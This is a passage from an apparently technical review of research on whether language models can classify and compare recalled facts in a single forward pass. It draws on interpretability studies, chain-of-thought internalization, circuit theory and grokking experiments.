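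Brauer and colleagues also used a method called the logit lens to look at what the models computed at the dots. It converts a vector from a middle layer into token probabilities as if the vector had come from the last layer. In DeepSeek V3, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

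The logit lens is a coarse tool, but a second test supports its result. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's stored results at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the model then answered the second question with the first question's exact answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore held information that affected the answer in at least some cases.

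As in the biography results, the model seems to find the facts but often fails to combine them. Filler may help by letting it try a lookup more than once, or look up two facts in different places, but it still got most two-fact questions wrong.

### Removing written steps gradually

Another approach is to teach the model with written steps and then remove them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to multiply by writing out the partial products, such as 48 and 360 for 12 × 34, before the answer. They then removed tokens from the start of the written steps, a few at a time, and kept training the model on what was left.

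In symbols, let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the written steps, and y the answer. Once the first s tokens are gone, training raises the probability

P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

Once training has removed all the written reasoning steps, only the answer remains. GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers like the main biography model, then multiplied two nine-digit numbers directly with 99% accuracy. The same model trained on direct answers from the start scored 0% on that task and 29% with four-digit numbers.

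The process is fragile. The steps for nine-digit multiplication are about 246 tokens long, and Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the training data. In tests with seven-digit numbers, removing sixteen tokens per pass failed, and removing tokens from the end instead of the start gave much worse results. Only one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed learned the task.

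Gradual removal may succeed because the model starts every stage with parameters that can already solve the problem with slightly more text. It has to make up for only a few missing tokens, and the remaining steps still show it what to compute. A model trained on a mix of hinted and direct examples could instead keep two separate methods, one for each kind of question. Deng and colleagues do include a little mixing, removing extra tokens early in about 2% of cases to prepare the model for the next stage. Training didn't recover without this, so mixing seems to help when the two kinds of example differ only slightly.

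Pfau and colleagues found mixed results when the difference was larger. On a simpler task with pairs instead of triples, adding examples with written steps to the direct-answer training data made the model's direct answers worse. In some tests with triples, the added examples made direct answers better.

It isn't clear that gradual removal would work for Anya's birth month, because the hint is a single token and removing it takes the model straight from writing the fact to answering directly. A comparison allows one intermediate stage, in which the model writes Sabrina's month but not Anya's. One could also lengthen the hint to something like "October, 10, even" and remove it piece by piece. Deng and colleagues tested only multiplication and school-level word problems, where the numbers are in the question. The benefit was smaller on the word problems, where Mistral 7B scored 38% after direct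 training, 51% after gradual removal and 68% when it wrote the steps.

A later theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), studies the same method on finding the parity of a set of bits, another task whose inputs are all in the prompt. The steps form a tree in which each step combines earlier results. Training replaces the steps with blank padding in batches that match the tree's levels, so the model keeps the extra positions that Deng's method removes.

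### Does writing also improve recall?

The hints in the biography experiments don't seem to make recall itself easier. The model writes the month first, so it still has to recall it in a single forward pass. With 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month in 91.0% of its parity hints, and in the relabelling test it gave the month's number directly 91.6% of the time.

Today's reasoning models write much more than a single fact before they answer, and the extra text can help them recall the fact in the first place. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning, mostly on questions that need only one fact. Reasoning made all three more likely to produce the right answer. The benefit was no larger for the minority of questions that needed several steps, so it doesn't seem to come mainly from breaking a question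 into parts.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with switching reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model to its reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. On the first set, however, performance declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

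The content of the reasoning matters too. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it first listed the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of many sampled answers was correct.

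Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of that difference. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

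Reasoning seems to help most with facts that are hard to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. The leading models it tested could recall 10–20% of facts only with reasoning. Models may not make full use of reasoning for recall by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding an instruction to think step by step raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by a little over one point. Further training on recall questions taught models to reason more effectively about what they knew.

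The biography model already recalls nearly all of the majors, so better recall can't explain why hints help it rank them. Better recall could explain part of the improvement when a large model compares real people with reasoning switched on. To measure how much of that improvement comes from combining facts, a test has to include only facts that the model can also recall with reasoning switched off.

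## Is the number of layers the bottleneck?

A natural explanation for why hints help is that one forward pass has too few layers. On this account, the early and middle layers gather facts about Anya at the position of her name, and later layers copy her birth month to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Only then can the model use the remaining layers to classify October as even and answer "yes". If the month arrives at layer 11 of 12, few layers remain for this step. A written "October" enters at the first layer, so the model can use all twelve to classify it.

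Researchers can test the claims about layer order by looking inside models. They have mostly done this with models larger than the biography models, on questions that ask for one fact or a chain of two.

### How a fact reaches the answer position

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced recall in a 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. For each model, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple.

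Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the name "Beats Music" in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when they did this in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the information requested, reduced the probability by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. So the request seems to reach the last position before the fact does.

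Before that, the model adds facts about the subject to the vector at the name. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into token probabilities, as the logit lens does, and checked how many of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. They then erased the output of either attention or the MLPs, the small networks that transform each position separately, over ten consecutive layers of GPT-2. Erasing the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while erasing attention cut it by less than 30%.

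The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the candidate tokens of the name's vector, so the vector alone doesn't single it out. Attention in the upper layers usually picks out the answer. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top token of at least one attention update to the last position.

Later studies find a similar order but disagree about the exact layers. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) places subject information in layers 0–14 and the recalled answer in layers 15–31, at the last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that the most important component also varies by model, with early MLPs mattering most in the GPT family and early attention in most Qwen models.

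A model can have a fact ready at the name's position in a very early layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the name's vector at one layer, copied it into every higher layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. In about four fifths of cases, they could also force the model to assemble the same fact through a different set of layers, which finished much later, so recall doesn't seem to happen in any single layer.

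These results weaken the case that recall uses up nearly all the layers, but they don't rule it out. The last position still has to pick out the fact after the name's vector is ready. Most of Hochman's prompts also put the request before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?", by contrast, the request comes after the name. A position can read only earlier text, so the vector at Anya's name can't depend on the request.

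Training on biographies also doesn't reward the model for finishing recall early, since it only needs to have "October" ready after layer 12, the last layer. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that models keep the information they need to predict the next token. When a prompt asked for an element's atomic number, the researchers could predict the element's group in the periodic table from early and middle layers, but much less accurately from later ones. For a parity question, the next token is "yes" or "no", so a model trained only on recall may not have the month available in a usable form at the last position.

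### Feeding a later state back into an earlier layer

Two-hop questions are a stricter test of the idea that order matters, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave three Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder.

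For the first hop, they compared this prompt with others that described someone else, such as the singer of "Thriller". Wonder's name was more probable inside the model with this prompt in about 70% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. For the second hop, they strengthened that internal signal, and in about 60% of cases the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when the prompt names Wonder. Both effects occurred about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

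Larger models were better at the first hop but hardly better at the second. The largest Llama 2 model has far more layers than the smallest, so a shortage of layers alone doesn't predict this result. A shortage could still explain it if larger models also finish the first hop at a later layer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured when each hop finishes. Their prompts included "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires identifying John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They removed prompts that a model could answer with part of the question missing, since those might not need both facts. They compared prompts that a model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

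The researchers read internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe an entity. The model's description reveals what the vector represents. They looked for Lennon at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and for Ono at the last position of the original prompt.

They also tested a fix called back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, then ran the same prompt again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model process its intermediate result a second time without writing any text.

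| Model | Layers | First fact appears, correct cases (mean layer) | First fact appears, failed cases (mean layer) | Answer appears, correct cases (mean layer) | Failures that some back-patch at the last position fixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57.8 |
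| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 61.8 |

In all six models, the first fact appeared before the answer on average, as the serial account predicts. The evidence that a late first fact causes failure is weaker. The first fact came clearly later in failed cases for LLaMA 3 8B, but in two of the six models it came slightly earlier. These averages cover only the 41% to 78% of cases in which Patchscopes could find the first fact.

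Biran and colleagues tried back-patching on six models at two positions, and it fixed between 32% and 66% of the failures. They counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. No fixed pair could do better, and most would do worse. This scoring would be useless for a yes/no question like Anya's, because at least one of 500 attempts would probably be right by luck. To test back-patching on parity, researchers would have to choose the pair of layers in advance.

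Still, a guess is much less likely to be right when the answer is "Yoko Ono" than when it is "yes", so the result is good evidence that many failed runs contained useful information that the later layers couldn't finish processing. In LLaMA 3 70B, the first fact appeared around layer 29 in the failed cases where it could be found. About 50 layers remained, so the model doesn't seem to have run out of layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that the later layers may lack the knowledge for the second lookup, while the earlier layers have it.

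In *Back Attention* (2025), Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou changed the model so that lower layers could read the vectors of higher ones. This let a one-layer transformer match the accuracy of a two-layer one, and it improved the accuracy of four pretrained models on five datasets. But they also traced many two-hop failures to the stage where the model extracts the final answer and several candidates compete, so a missing or late first fact isn't the only problem.

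Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops and found that the answer can appear at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity. In LLaMA 3 8B, two-hop questions followed the expected order: the intermediate entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. With four hops, the answer appeared at the last position at layer 4.2, while the first intermediate entity appeared at the subject's name at layer 5.6.

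A model that worked strictly hop by hop couldn't do this. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of a question can directly activate likely answers, and that deeper layers then select among them. They suggest that back-patching may work by restoring this early signal. If so, its success doesn't show that the model needed more layers. Their method is noisy in the shallowest layers, but the reversal for four-hop questions remained after they filtered the output.

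### What the theorems cover

Theory also supports the serial account. Because a forward pass has a fixed depth, theorists compare it to a circuit of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. The number of gates can grow with the input, but the longest path through them cannot.

The limit depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, whose circuits include gates that take a majority vote. For numbers of fixed precision, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a tighter limit, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates.

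Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve a larger class of problems, but a few steps may not be enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length. Under standard assumptions, a logarithmic number of steps is still too few to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

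He and colleagues give a clear example of a task where the number of layers is the limit. They trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, in which order matters and each product depends on the one before. Models that wrote out the running product solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. Models that answered directly did well on short sequences, but their accuracy fell to chance as the sequences grew. Adding layers increased the length at which this happened.

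Anya's question involves no such growing sequence. There are twelve months, and a table with twelve entries gives the parity of each. Adding people enlarges the store of birthdays but doesn't add steps to the parity rule. The theorems therefore don't settle whether twelve layers are enough, but the biography experiments do, because the twelve-layer model that Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on 50,000 people usually got month parity right.

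### Two meanings of parity

A famous result about parity concerns strings of bits, whereas the task here is to tell whether a number is even or odd, so the result does not directly explain the failure. The parity of a string depends on whether it contains an even or odd number of ones, and it can differ from the parity of the number the string represents. For example, September is month 9, which is 1001 in binary. Nine is odd, but 1001 contains two ones, so the string's parity is even.

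The parity of a number depends only on its last digit, however long the number is. Finding the parity of a string of bits is harder because changing any bit reverses the answer, so a circuit has to use all of them. A standard theorem of circuit theory shows that AC⁰ circuits, the more limited class, cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings. TC⁰ circuits can, because majority gates allow them to count the ones.

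Theoretical work on chain of thought often uses strings of bits, as in the paper on gradually removing written steps. Its results may help explain why some functions of many inputs are hard for a model to learn, but they don't apply to a question about one month.

### How much computation does the label need?

If the month is available at the answer position in a suitable form, the model can find its parity with a single linear readout, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds the results. Let v₁ to v₁₂ be the vectors that represent the twelve months there, each with 768 entries, and suppose that they are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any twelve target values y₁ to y₁₂, some list of weights w satisfies

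w · vᵢ = yᵢ for every month i

One can write the solution down. If V is the matrix whose rows are the twelve vectors, and y is the list of targets, then

w = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹y

Linear independence guarantees that the inverse exists. If the target is +1 for even months and −1 for odd ones, the sign of the readout gives the parity. The same method works for all 4,096 ways of dividing twelve months into two labelled groups. It also works for 100 majors, since a 768-dimensional space can contain 100 independent vectors.

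A transformer already ends with a readout of this kind, because it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the last vector's entries. So in principle, once the model has the month in this form, it can answer "yes" without another layer.

Comparison is no harder than classification once both facts are at the answer position. Suppose that position holds the sum vᵢ + uⱼ, where vᵢ represents the first person's month and uⱼ the second person's. If all 24 vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector w with w · vᵢ = i and w · uⱼ = −j for every i and j. The readout w · (vᵢ + uⱼ) is then i − j, which is positive exactly when the first person's month is later.

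The model can also name the difference. It gives each possible difference k the score

2k(i − j) − k²

This score is highest when k equals i − j. It is a linear readout plus a constant for each k, and one fixed entry in the vector can supply these constants. Subtracting majors needs 200 independent vectors, which also fit in 768 dimensions. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the model can do them in the same layers.

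The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose the model represented the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. A linear readout could still name every month by giving the highest score to the one whose direction matches the vector. But a straight line divides a circle into only two arcs, so no single linear readout could separate odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones, which alternate around the circle. A model can therefore recall every month perfectly and still need one MLP, which is part of one extra layer, to compute parity.

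Existing evidence supports only part of the assumption. Allen-Zhu and Li used an almost linear readout to predict people's attributes from the vectors at their names, and Hochman and colleagues cite similar findings for many relations in pretrained models. These results concern only the name's position, and they show only that the attribute can be identified, which would also be possible with the circle. Real vectors also carry other information, which acts as noise. If the month vectors are nearly linearly dependent, the readout needs large weights, which amplify that noise.

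### Where the rule is stored

The results of the relabelling test in the biography experiments are hard to reconcile with a shortage of layers alone. The model could usually give the luckiness number of a person's major (28 for Anya's), but it usually failed to give that number modulo 5 (3 for Anya's). Both tasks require looking up the major and then mapping it to a number. If the model retrieved the major in a layer too late for any further mapping, it should have failed at both.

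Relabelling may need no further step, as a defender of the serial account could point out, because fine-tuning can make "28" respond to the pattern that used to produce "Communications". But if the majors have independent vectors, "3" can respond to twenty of these patterns just as directly. If they don't, one more MLP would be enough to group them, and the model would have to find the major one layer earlier. Either way, the difficulty is in learning a suitable readout or moving recall to an earlier layer.

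More layers alone didn't solve the problem either. Allen-Zhu and Li's 24-layer model was still almost always wrong when subtracting majors, though it also had to learn many more people.

The serial account survives only as a claim that the model may finish recalling a fact above the layers that store the rule for classifying it. When a model learns parity from text that contains "October", the token enters at the first layer, and early layers can learn to mark it as even. When the model recalls October from Anya's name, the month may first appear at the answer position several layers higher, above the layers that learned the rule. Each layer has its own parameters, so the higher layers can't use the rule unless they learn a copy of it. Biran's explanation of two-hop failures has the same form. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) suggests changing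 the architecture so that layers share more of their knowledge.

This version could explain why practice with hints carried over so little to direct answers. It would also explain why direct accuracy on parity improved with more direct examples, since the model would have to learn a copy of the rule in its higher layers from those examples.

The number of layers doesn't explain why months were so much easier than majors. The copied table needs 100 entries for majors and only twelve for months, but the model did learn a 100-entry table for the luckiness numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning method may have contributed, because it left the MLPs fixed, and MLPs are the natural place to learn a grouping that a linear readout can't make. But fine-tuning every parameter worked even worse, so training failed to find the solution even when it could change the MLPs.

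## Can longer or different training teach silent comparison?

A model with enough layers to classify or compare stored facts may still never learn to do it, because fine-tuning only rewards right answers about the people in the training questions. In a parity run with 10,000 people, the model can memorize which names go with "yes" and which with "no" without using the birth months it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li note that training accuracy can easily reach 100%. After that, almost no training error remains, so further steps change the model very little, even if it is wrong about everyone else.

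Memorizing comparisons pair by pair is impractical, because the 50,000 people in the largest run form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs and fine-tuning used only 2.4 million sequences. But the model could instead memorize a score for each person, such as a second copy of the luckiness of Anya's major. Comparing these scores would work only for the people in the training questions.

### Why some labels teach less than others

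In the relabelling task, everyone whose answer is 28 studied Communications. Their names have little else in common, so training strengthens the link between that major and that answer. In the modulo 5 task, the people whose answer is 3 are spread across twenty majors. They have less in common, so the model can more easily fit the answers using accidental features of individual names.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of values (100 for majors), K the number of labels and M the number of people in training. Suppose that the vector at each name is v + u, where v depends only on the major and u is random and unique to the person. Suppose also that the vectors v for different majors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the model starts by giving every label the same probability, the first training step changes the readout for label c in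 proportion to the average, over the training people, of

(1_c − 1/K)(v + u)

Here 1_c is 1 if c is the person's label and 0 otherwise. For a held-out person, the v parts favour the right label over any particular wrong one by 1/N. The u parts, which amount to memorization, add a random error with a variance proportional to 2/(KM). To keep the error small compared with the advantage, the number of people must grow in proportion to

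N²/K

In relabelling, K = N. If g values share each label, then K = N/g, and the model needs g times as many people.

The biography results allow a test. Each label in the modulo 6 task covers two months, so the model should find the month about as often in a run with 10,000 people as in a relabelling run with 5,000. The earlier formula, r + (1 − r)c, then gives a predicted accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li don't make these predictions, but their results include the numbers needed to calculate them.

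| Question | People in fine-tuning | Matching relabelling run | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month modulo 6 | 5,000 | 2,500 people, 51.5% correct | 59.6 | 55.6 |
| Month modulo 6 | 10,000 | 5,000 people, 74.2% correct | 78.5 | 76.4 |
| Month modulo 6 | 50,000 | 25,000 people, 97.9% correct | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Major modulo 20 | 50,000 | 10,000 people, 30.1% correct | 33.6 | 33.4 |

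The same four predictions for the Llama version are all within 6 points. Parity has six months per label, so no relabelling run matches it exactly, but the results with 25,000 and 50,000 people fall between the predictions from the nearest runs. For majors modulo 5, the matching run would have only 2,500 people, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test relabelling of majors with so few.

This calculation does much better than counting the bits in each answer, which couldn't explain why majors were so hard to classify. It also explains why the month modulo 6 was easier than parity. A shortage of layers would not explain why the number of people should depend on how many values share a label. The calculation is crude, since it covers one training step of a single readout, and it was made after the results it explains. A proper test would vary the size of the groups while keeping the attribute the same.

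### Answers that depend on several facts at once

Subtraction gives an even weaker signal. A difference of −71 between two majors leaves 29 possibilities for each person's major, and a difference of 1 leaves 99. The model can infer little about the answer from one major without the other.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of this problem in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*. The model must compute the parity of k bits in a string of n, and learn from examples which k bits count. If three bits count, knowing one or two of them still leaves both answers equally likely. No single bit is correlated with the answer, so training has no partial progress to build on.

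Written steps let training find the relevant bits separately. If the training text gives the running parity after each relevant bit, each written token depends only on the previous one and one more bit.

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can represent the answer without written steps, but that the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with k, the number of bits that affect the answer. With written steps, a number of examples roughly proportional to n, the total number of bits, is enough. In their experiments with 100 bits, a one-layer model without steps failed to learn within 10 million examples when four or more bits mattered. With steps, it learned every case they tried, including the one where all 100 mattered.

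The theorems apply to a simplified transformer and a limited range of k. The negative result also assumes that the model is too small to store much information about past examples, and that training passes over the data a fixed number of times. The theorems don't cover stored facts, because all the bits are in the prompt, but they show that a function can be easy for a model to represent and still very hard to learn from final answers alone.

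Training repeatedly on the same examples can overcome the negative result. Wen and colleagues tested models on 20-bit inputs in which only six bits mattered. Most of the models reached perfect accuracy without written steps after up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of the possible inputs. With written steps, five passes were enough. More varied data didn't always help. A four-layer model learned the task from 50,000 examples but failed with a million.

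### Training long past a perfect fit

Transformers can also learn to compare stored facts if training lasts long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on 1,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values. The training data included all 20,000 of these basic facts.

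The training data also included comparisons, such as "in terms of age, the first entity is younger than the second". The answer could be younger, older or the same, and always answering "older" would be right 47.5% of the time. The researchers left 10% of the basic facts out of the training comparisons. From the other 18,000, they made about 130,000 comparisons, or 7.2 per fact. Each comparison used two facts, so each fact appeared in about 14. The training data covered less than 1% of the possible comparisons.

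The model first fitted its training data but did poorly on new comparisons. Much later, it learned to answer new comparisons too, including those between facts that appeared in no training comparison. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Wang and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and describe the generalization as robust. They tested ratios from 3.6 to 12.6 comparisons per basic fact, and higher ratios made the model generalize sooner.

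In a harder version of the task, the training data left out the set-aside values, so the model had to work them out from comparisons with other entities. With about 30 comparisons per stated fact, it answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, where guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2024, scored 28.7% with all the stated facts in its prompt. Its score fell to 11.3% when it was allowed to write out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the answer couldn't be decided. The two models weren't tested on equal terms, since the small model had trained extensively on these facts, but its result shows how accurate silent comparison can become.

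Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to a difference in how much each solution must store. With F basic facts and a ratio of φ, a model that memorizes everything must store (1 + φ)F items, or 8.2F at a ratio of 7.2. A model that applies the comparison rule needs only the F basic facts and the rule. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so favours solutions that store less. Their tests on two-hop questions support this account, because stronger weight decay made the model generalize sooner. Adding data at a fixed ratio made no difference.

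### Why comparison generalizes and two-hop questions don't

To find out how the grokked model compares facts, Wang and colleagues ran it with one input word changed, copied one internal vector from that run into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed. They also read the vectors with the logit lens. In the lower five layers, the model retrieves each entity's value at that entity's position. It separately prepares the three possible answers at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the two values and choose one of these answers.

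After grokking, the vector for the second entity at layer 5 doesn't depend on the first entity, so the two lookups are separate. Both lookups use the lower layers, and the model needs to store each fact only once. A fact that has never been part of a comparison is stored in the same place as the others, so the upper layers can use it in the same way.

Two-hop questions don't allow this, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. Wang and colleagues trained the same design on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with two-hop questions about 95% of the facts. The model had fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about those facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. But on two-hop questions about the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after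 2 million steps.

The grokked model does the first lookup in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second lookup. Training doesn't reward the model for making that copy if the fact never appears in that role. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports that *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds the same asymmetry. A model can use a new fact for the first lookup, but it can use a fact for the second only if the fact appeared in that role during training.

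*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* fixes this by changing the training data. It repeats every basic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves the fact to the position it would have in the second half of a two-hop question. With 200 entities, the model then answered two-hop questions about the held-out facts perfectly, although it had never trained on such questions. The fix failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, apparently because the ordinary facts connect that format to the two-hop questions in training. With 2,000 entities, the model improved but didn't reach full accuracy in the same number of training steps.

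### Why the biography models didn't learn to compare

The grokked model could compare facts that had never been part of a comparison, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models hardly learned to compare majors. The two experiments differ in many ways, and each study used only one setting for most of the factors that differ.

| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li | Did either study vary it for comparison? |
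|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Facts and comparisons together, from scratch | Biographies first, then fine-tuning | No |
| Length of training | Long after a perfect fit, with 512 examples per step | 50,000 steps, with 48 sequences per step | Wang and colleagues only |
| Comparisons per basic fact | 3.6 to 12.6 | About 48 or more with 50,000 people, if pairs rarely repeat | Yes, higher ratios were faster |
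| Values per attribute | 20 | 12 months, 28 days or 100 majors | Only across different attributes |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 | No |
| What the test holds out | Some facts about each entity, on average | Everything about half of the people | No |
| Wording | Attribute before both entities | First name before the attribute | No |

The share of comparison data probably isn't the reason. If each sequence held one new pair, the largest biography run had far more comparisons per person than Wang and colleagues needed. Parity, however, allows at most one classification per person, because each birth month has only one parity. Classifying the same months in other ways as well, such as by season or half of the year, would raise that number, but Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on each classification separately.

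The number of values is a more likely reason. In the biography experiments, months were much easier to compare than majors, which fits the calculation about weak labels. But the model also had to learn an arbitrary order for majors from scratch, with 100 places instead of 12. These results don't show what would happen to Wang's model with 100 values per attribute.

The biography test is stricter than Wang's because it holds out whole people. In Wang's experiment, an entity whose age never appears in a training comparison usually appears in comparisons of other attributes, so the model has practiced using that entity's name in comparisons. A held-out person like Anya appears in no training questions. The stricter test can't be the whole explanation, though, because the biography model could usually relabel the majors of held-out people correctly.

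The order of training could matter a great deal. When comparisons are part of training from the start, they can influence which layers store the facts. Fine-tuning begins after the model has learned the facts, perhaps in layers too high for the comparison to use. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training order had a large effect on recall. With only one biography per person, models that learned the biographies before training on questions could rarely answer plain questions about held-out people, while models that trained on both together answered over 85% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't try mixed training for classification or comparison.

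Fine-tuning may also have stopped too early. Allen-Zhu and Li preferred LoRA because full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, led to more overfitting: the model fitted the training questions without generalizing. But in a grokking experiment, the model overfits before it generalizes, so full fine-tuning might outperform LoRA with much longer training.

Repetition alone wasn't enough, at least within the range tested. If each sequence held one question, the parity run with 2,500 people went through its questions 960 times, while the much more accurate run with 50,000 people went through its own only 48 times. So adding people helped more than adding passes, although neither run was as long as Wang's.

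### Using new facts after grokking

A model that has learned a general method of combining facts should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with two-hop questions and a looped transformer, which uses the same layers repeatedly. After the model grokked the task, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and the two-hop questions about those old facts.

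The model could immediately use a new fact for the first lookup and an old one for the second. When the second lookup needed a new fact, the model usually found the right intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. To succeed, it would have needed another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Sharing layers should have made a second copy of the facts unnecessary, so where the facts are stored can't fully explain this failure.

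He and colleagues also question whether grokking matters. They trained another model on extra two-hop questions that used each held-out fact at least once in every role the test required. It reached high accuracy within 300,000 training steps, compared with about a million for the first model. Its internal steps and its performance on new facts matched the first model's. Better coverage in the training data could therefore replace much of the extra training.

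High accuracy after a long delay doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the intended method. When the extra questions used the held-out facts only for the second lookup, test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the intermediate entity didn't appear in the middle layers. This model later memorized new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

He and colleagues didn't test comparison. If a grokked comparison model stores new facts where it stores the old ones, both lookups should work immediately, since each resembles the first lookup of a two-hop question. If fine-tuning stores the new facts somewhere else, the model might recall them but be unable to compare them. To test this, researchers could add facts about new people to a grokked model and ask it to compare those people before any further training on comparisons.

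### Real facts and larger datasets

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to reproduce grokking with facts from Wikipedia. Their source, the question dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, had only about one combined fact for every two basic facts, so they used a language model to generate more, including some false ones. They reached 1,000 basic facts and 8,000 comparisons, then trained an eight-layer model from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

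The added data raised accuracy from 59% to 96% on comparisons of facts that were not in the training comparisons. On two-hop questions, the same approach raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%, so the contrast Wang and colleagues found also appears with realistic data. The paper's abstract claims 95–100% accuracy on the dataset, but the model reached that only on comparisons, and only when the facts were short statements. With full Wikipedia paragraphs, it generalized poorly.

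These comparisons are also easier than ranking birthdays because the model only has to judge whether two places are in the same country, without putting values in order. The original examples also came from only five countries. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three runs, though they put the variation between runs at only one or two points.

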